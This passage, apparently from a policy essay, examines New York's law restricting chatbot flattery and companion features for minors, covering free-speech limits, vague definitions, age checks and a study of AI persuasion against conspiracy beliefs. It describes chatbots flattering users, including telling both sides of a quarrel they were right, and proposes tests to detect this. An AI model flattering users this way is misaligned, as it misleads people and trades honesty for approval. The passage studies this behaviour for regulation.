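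Free speech is a harder problem, at least in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and New York's ban on flattery also restricts content because of its supposed effect on the young. New York could cite the court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on sexual websites, though that decision concerned material that states may keep from children, which has never included flattery. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all. A rule about conduct, such as ending the session promptly when a user asks, is probably safer in court than a ban on certain kinds of sentence.

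The line between encouragement and flattery is also vague. Popular AI asks whether "That's a smart question" would break New York's law, which does not define flattery. An earlier draft of the law covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final version dropped that condition. A cautious company might therefore stop its AI tutor from praising good homework.

Regulators could reduce the vagueness by testing for patterns across many conversations. They could give a chatbot the same quarrel twice, once from each side. If it tells each person that they were right and the other was wrong, it is flattering at least one of them. Regulators could also compare chatbots with human judges, as Cheng and colleagues did. New York's attorney general has the power to write regulations and could adopt such tests, but unless that happens, operators have to guess.

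Age checks burden adults to protect children. An adult who wants an affectionate companion in New York will have to show her age to a company she may not trust with that information. To reduce this burden, the law requires operators to offer more than one method of checking, including one that works without government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the operator, and to delete the data immediately. The Digital Fairness Act's profiling rules, by contrast, don't require traders to collect extra data to find out who is a minor. This is better for adults' privacy, but it leaves children unprotected when the trader doesn't know their age. An operator can also avoid the checks by removing the restricted features for everybody, including adults.

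Minors may lose useful tools as well. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) that the bill would in effect shut minors out of educational and general-purpose software. Its criticism addressed an earlier version, which used the term "advanced chatbot". The legislature renamed the term but kept the broad definition, so the objection to its breadth still applies. A homework assistant remains legal if it drops the twelve features, so "ban" is too strong a word. Supporters consider that loss reasonable. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* that nobody under 18 should use unsafe companion chatbots.

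Finally, rules against influence could prevent persuasion that does people good. The best-known example comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 99.2% of them true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

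None of the rules described here caps how far a chatbot may change people's minds, which would rule out these conversations. Article 5 of the AI Act targets manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, and answering someone's evidence with accurate facts is not such a technique. New York's law would still let a chatbot give a teenager the same facts, as long as it didn't present them as its personal opinion or plead with him to change his mind.

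Disclosure may reduce useful persuasion more than these restrictions do, because the intent disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested made people discount accurate claims too. A ban on deception would leave sound evidence as persuasive as before.
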